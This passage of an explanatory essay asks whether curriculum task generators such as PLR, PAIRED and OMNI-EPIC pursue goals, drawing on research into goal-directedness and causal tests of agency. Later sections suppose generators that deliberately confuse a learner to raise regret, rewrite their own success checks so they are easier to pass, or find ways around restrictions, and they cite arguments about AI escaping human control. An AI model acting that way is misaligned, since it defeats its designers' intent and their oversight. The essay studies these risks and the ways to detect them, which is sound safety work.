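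These numbers are not very informative, though, because the candidate goal is so close to the choice itself. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking whatever actions it takes. A more informative candidate would be an effect on the learner, such as its skill at the end of training. To test that, researchers would have to train learners under many selection rules and see which choices produce skilled learners.

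The difficulty of the goal matters too. In a small grid world, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when it had to reach a single square but only 16.8 when any of three squares would do, because less precise behavior can also reach a bigger target. Making a learner improve somewhat is an easy goal that random sampling often achieves, so a generator that achieves it gives little evidence of pursuing that goal.

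Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. They measure how much of its ability a system uses:

(actual result − result of random choice) / (best result the system's abilities allow − result of random choice)

A score of 1 means a model makes full use of its abilities. The language models tested, all from early 2025 or before, could estimate a block's height by measuring it repeatedly. When the estimate was only one step in building a tower, the models took fewer measurements and did worse than their abilities allowed.

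The result depends heavily on what we think a system can do. In the earlier example with two rounds of practice left, a greedy generator practices task A twice and gains 0.20 in total, while the best plan, B and then C, gains 0.65. Random choices gain about 0.17 on average. If the generator could have worked out that B leads to C, it scores 0.07, which counts as nearly aimless. If it can only measure past progress, 0.20 was the best it could do, so it scores 1, which counts as fully goal-directed.

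Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If a maze contains no cheese, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. Similarly, a regret-maximizing generator looks the same as a random one once the learner masters every task, because all its options then score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish similar goals, such as eating a particular piece of cheese and eating any piece. PAIRED's generator could be pursuing regret or just a large gap between the antagonist's result and the learner's. The two mostly coincided in the mazes but diverged on the race tracks.

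Looking inside a system may help show whether it has a goal. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grid mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. From this behavior alone, an observer couldn't tell a weak desire for keys from distraction. Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers on the model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the maze and the moves the model was planning, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. Nobody seems to have examined a task generator this way, but researchers could check whether PAIRED's generator network represents the regret a maze will produce.

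### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a causal test for agency. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change what it chooses.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to step left or right. It lands where it meant to 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, by stepping right, and 30% by stepping left. Stepping left becomes the better choice if an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. If the mouse has enough trials to learn about the change and then switches, it passes. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it fails because it would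 not change size if the pipe were wider.

The method also distinguishes ends from means. If the experimenter breaks the link between where the mouse lands and whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, which shows that landing on a particular side was only a means of getting cheese.

The system needs a chance to adapt, so the result depends on whether we count training as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as an agent while training continues, since a different environment would lead to a different policy. Once researchers freeze the policy, the system generally no longer passes the test. For example, training in other mazes would have produced other behavior in the mouse that runs to the corner, but the trained mouse runs there regardless. A frozen policy might still pass if it can learn within an attempt, as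 a language model can from its prompt.

### From choosing tasks to having a goal

Generators often set goals for learners, at least in the everyday sense. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a simulated world with a ball and a moving target. OMNI-EPIC could write a reward for hitting the target with the ball, or leave the world unchanged and penalize the robot whenever the ball touches the target. But a program that picked rewards by rolling dice would also set the learner goals without having any of its own. To show that a generator has a goal takes a further argument:

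1. If something adjusts a system's choices so as to bring about an outcome, that outcome is the system's goal.
2. Programming or training adjusts a generator's choices so as to raise its score.
3. So a generator has a goal, which is a high score.

The first premise has to specify what does the adjusting, as a thermostat shows. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by turning on the heater when the room is cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, since designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different device. If only the designer does the adjusting, the goal belongs to the designer rather than the thermostat.

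Natural selection raises a different problem for the causal test, because an evolving population seems to pass it with reproduction as its goal. In nineteenth-century England, soot darkened the trees in industrial areas, and dark peppered moths became common there because birds overlooked them. After the air became cleaner, pale moths returned. Different colors spread because the effect of wing color had changed, yet nothing in this process foresees an outcome. Anyone who thinks it absurd to say natural selection has a goal has to require more than adjustment, for instance that the system represent the outcome in advance. By that standard, a generator would have a goal only if it internally predicted what its tasks will do.

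The second premise is false of some generators, because they rank options by a score without choosing them in order to raise it. Similarly, a school inspector might list pupils' mistakes from worst to mildest, while a teacher sets exercises on whatever is at the top. If the exercises began to make those mistakes worse, the inspector would still rank mistakes by the same rule, and the same ones would stay at the top.

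### Which generators pass the causal test

The obvious way to test whether a generator has a goal is to change how practice affects the learner. Random sampling fails this test because it draws tasks from the same distribution whether practice helps the learner, harms it or has no effect.

**PLR** behaves much like the inspector. It replays tasks even though practice normally improves the learner and lowers the tasks' estimated regret. If its goal were high future scores, it would avoid any practice that taught the learner something. It also keeps replaying a task when practice does harm, which it would stop doing if its goal were a skilled learner. Suppose a bug reverses the learner's updates, so that practice on Frontier lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.4. Frontier's MaxMC score then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and PLR replays it more often.

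PLR does respond to one effect of its choices, which is the new score a task gets after the learner attempts it. If someone swapped the labels of two stored tasks, PLR would score each one again after the learner's next attempt and soon correct the rankings. So its choices adapt to which task scores high now, but not to how practice affects the learner's later skill. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a model includes. A model of PLR that covered only the next attempt would make it look more like an agent than a model that included the learner's later skill would.

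With **learning progress**, the choice of task depends more closely on the effect of practice. If practice on a task stops helping, a curator that counts only gains will switch to other tasks. A curator that counts absolute progress is less reliable, because with the reversed updates it would count the falling success rate as progress and choose the task more often.

**PAIRED's generator** passes the test while it is still training. Suppose the learner could suddenly walk through walls. Walls would no longer create regret, and further training would lead the generator to rely on something else, such as the distance to the exit. By this test, its goal is high estimated regret. But its reward for each maze doesn't depend on how that maze changes the learner's later results, so training gives it no incentive to keep the learner weak, even though a weak learner would bring it more reward.

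A teacher that planned a whole curriculum would have such an incentive if its reward were total regret. Suppose two rounds remain. Maze X has a regret of 0.3, and one round of practice on it would lower that to 0.2. Maze Y has a regret of only 0.1, but practice on it would confuse the learner and raise X's regret to 0.9.

| Practice | Regret in the first round | Regret in the second round | Total |
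|---|---|---|---|
| X, then X | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Y, then X | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A generator that considers one task at a time picks X twice, and the learner improves. A teacher trained on the totals from many complete runs would learn to confuse the learner first. If its reward were signed progress, the same teacher would learn to teach prerequisites, as in the example with tasks A, B and C. A longer horizon therefore increases both the benefit of a good score and the harm of a bad one.

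**A prompted language model** gets its goal in words. In their prompt for OMNI, Zhang and colleagues tell the model that the agent's ultimate goal is to "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible" and ask it to help. The model's parameters stay fixed, whatever its labels do to the learner. Its input includes only which tasks the learner does well, not what earlier labels did, so it has little chance to detect on its own that practice has begun to do harm.

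But researchers can tell a language model about the change. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about people, who usually adapt once told that their actions have new consequences. An experimenter could add a line to the prompt saying that practicing wood collection now erases other skills. If the model then labeled wood tasks as not worth learning, it would pass in that situation, and its goal would be the learner's range of skills. No published experiment seems to have tried this. The result might also depend on the wording, as OMNI's choices did when the researchers supplied worked examples. If the experimenter deleted the line about the ultimate goal and the labels stayed the same, the goal would have to come from the model's training or the rest of the prompt.

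### The learner and the pair

During training, the learner together with its training algorithm passes the causal test, and its goal is the reward. The learner may pursue something else once training ends, and we can't always tell what from its behavior in training. If every maze a mouse trains in has cheese in the corner, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives the cheese and the corner the same score. They suggest that changing the environment could separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should still predict behavior after the change. In the maze example, the change would be to move the cheese out of the corner.

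The question is harder for the generator and learner as a pair. Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups choices into agents by which outcome variables they respond to, but it has a known flaw: it merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share the same reward. It would also merge the generator and antagonist in PAIRED, which share a reward. If the researcher's model contained only one variable for the difference in returns, the procedure would add the learner too, although the learner tries to lower the difference and the others try to raise it. So the procedure can't establish that a generator and a learner form a single agent.

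Two systems with separate objectives can still be described, in less detail, as one agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common learning method in which a "critic" is trained to predict the reward of each action accurately and an "actor" is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly. Together they form a system that pursues reward, because accurate predictions help the actor earn it. A progress-based teacher and its learner could fit the same description. A regret-maximizing generator and its learner fit it poorly, since their objectives conflict and the two can cycle without converging.

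Rajcic and Søgaard describe a related difficulty with two mice that look for the same cheese while watching each other. If one mouse turns away, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The standard diagrams for measuring goal-directedness assume a single agent whose payoff doesn't depend on what others decide. Methods from game theory can handle two agents, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A generator and a learner influence each other as the mice do. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest treating goal-directedness as something that emerges from such interactions and studying it in simulation.

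Designers usually want the learner to handle unfamiliar tasks well, and this goal is clearly theirs rather than the generator's or the learner's. If they decided to test the learner on race tracks instead of mazes, nothing in the training loop would change, because neither the generator nor the learner receives the test results. The designers would change the simulator. As with the thermostat, the system adapts only if we count its makers as part of it.

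### Systems that choose their own tasks

Some researchers build agents to set their own goals and call them "autotelic", from the Greek words for self and goal. In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues define a goal for such an agent as a description of a target together with a way to measure whether the agent has reached it. An autotelic agent has goals by this definition, and it is natural to call them its own because the part that chooses and the part that learns belong to one agent. The definition doesn't cover why the agent picks one goal over another. It could pick goals at random and still pursue each one competently. An agent that picks by learning progress also has something like a standing goal of improving.

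Zhang and colleagues write that OMNI "could be seen as AI selecting its own next task to learn". In the Crafter experiments, the researchers wrote the list of tasks, GPT-3 labeled them, and a much smaller network learned them. The word "own" is accurate only if we count both models and the program that connects them as one AI. The word applies more easily to *Absolute Zero*, where one model both writes and solves the problems.

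Novelty search passes the causal test for having a goal, although Stanley and Lehman seem to hold the opposite view, since they recommend searching without objectives. If someone rewired a robot so that its motor commands produced different movements, the search would keep different policies, the ones that now led to unfamiliar behavior. Its goal in this sense is novelty, which is consistent with Stanley and Lehman's rejection of fixed targets. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extended their argument from algorithms to human invention.

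Others want to avoid goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that capable AI agents could end up pursuing goals nobody gave them and escape human control. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but doesn't act to achieve anything. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. The paper argues that the system's predictions would be enough to design good experiments, so science wouldn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

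Designing an experiment is like choosing a training task, because both involve picking what to try next based on what it will teach. A Scientist AI could predict how much a learner would gain from each task, and a person or a simple program could then pick the task with the highest prediction. Training would reward the predictor only for accuracy, so it would have no incentive to make the learner better or worse. But the predictor and the picker together would pass the causal test, so a system can pursue a goal even if its most sophisticated part does not. If practice on a task began to do harm, new data would change the prediction and the picker would choose another task.

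The predictions could also influence their own accuracy. If the picker practices only tasks with high predictions, a predictor might score well by making forecasts that come true because it made them. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no influence. For task selection, the predictor would estimate the effect of practice if someone else had chosen the task. This should remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the picker still maximizes whatever the predictions measure. How safe the predictor and picker are together depends mostly on what the picker can do and who supervises it.

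### Time horizon, reach and persistence

A goal isn't dangerous in itself. Everitt and colleagues note that an AI would use unsafe means toward a longer-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed, and that many ethical principles require not pursuing a goal fully. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead an AI can plan, how widely it can act and how much it knows outside its specialty. The table compares generators by how far ahead they optimize, what they can change, and what happens if someone removes the task they favor.

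| Generator | Time horizon | What it can change | If someone removes its favored task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | The task's parameters | It draws another at random |
| PLR | The current ranking | Which stored task the learner replays | It moves down the ranking |
| ACCEL | The current ranking | Small parts of stored tasks | Edits to similar tasks may recreate it |
| PAIRED | One task | The layout of the maze | Further training may find another layout with high regret |
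| Whole-curriculum teacher | The whole training run | The order of tasks, at least | Further training may find another order |
| OMNI-EPIC | Depends on the model and prompt | Simulator code and the reward | The model proposes another task |

The time horizon matters because many harmful strategies bring reward only later. A generator whose reward ends with the current task gains nothing from a confused learner, or from extra computing time or access. A long horizon may also be detectable early. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. A generator that planned to benefit from a confused learner would have to confuse it first, so testing the learner throughout training could reveal the plan before it succeeded.

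Generators differ even more in what they can affect. The walls in PAIRED's maze can't affect anything outside the simulator, while OMNI-EPIC's Python programs can in principle read files or use a network unless the operator prevents it. Faldor and colleagues eventually want a system that can write any code, including code that installs and modifies simulators or creates new ones, so that it could create any task a computer can simulate. This would also give a goal-directed generator many more ways to get a high score. A generator that writes its own success checks, as OMNI-EPIC does, could also learn to make them easier to pass if its training rewarded successes.

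Persistence is the easiest of these features to test. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it collapse partway through, and recorded whether the model started again. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a broader test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It partly assesses whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. The test produces levels that are meant as thresholds for managing risk.

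Repeated attempts don't always indicate a goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that a language model asked to repeat the same action can get stuck in a loop, so a high number of attempts may reflect only that. In OMNI-EPIC, the surrounding program sets the limit of five attempts to repair broken code and would enforce it for any model. Reaching the same outcome by a different route is stronger evidence of a goal. Researchers could test for this by forbidding a generator to use the tasks it relies on most and measuring whether its score recovers. PAIRED's generator would probably recover by finding other layouts, which is harmless in a maze. A generator that writes unrestricted code and gets its reward at the end of a long training run could also recover by finding ways around the restriction itself.
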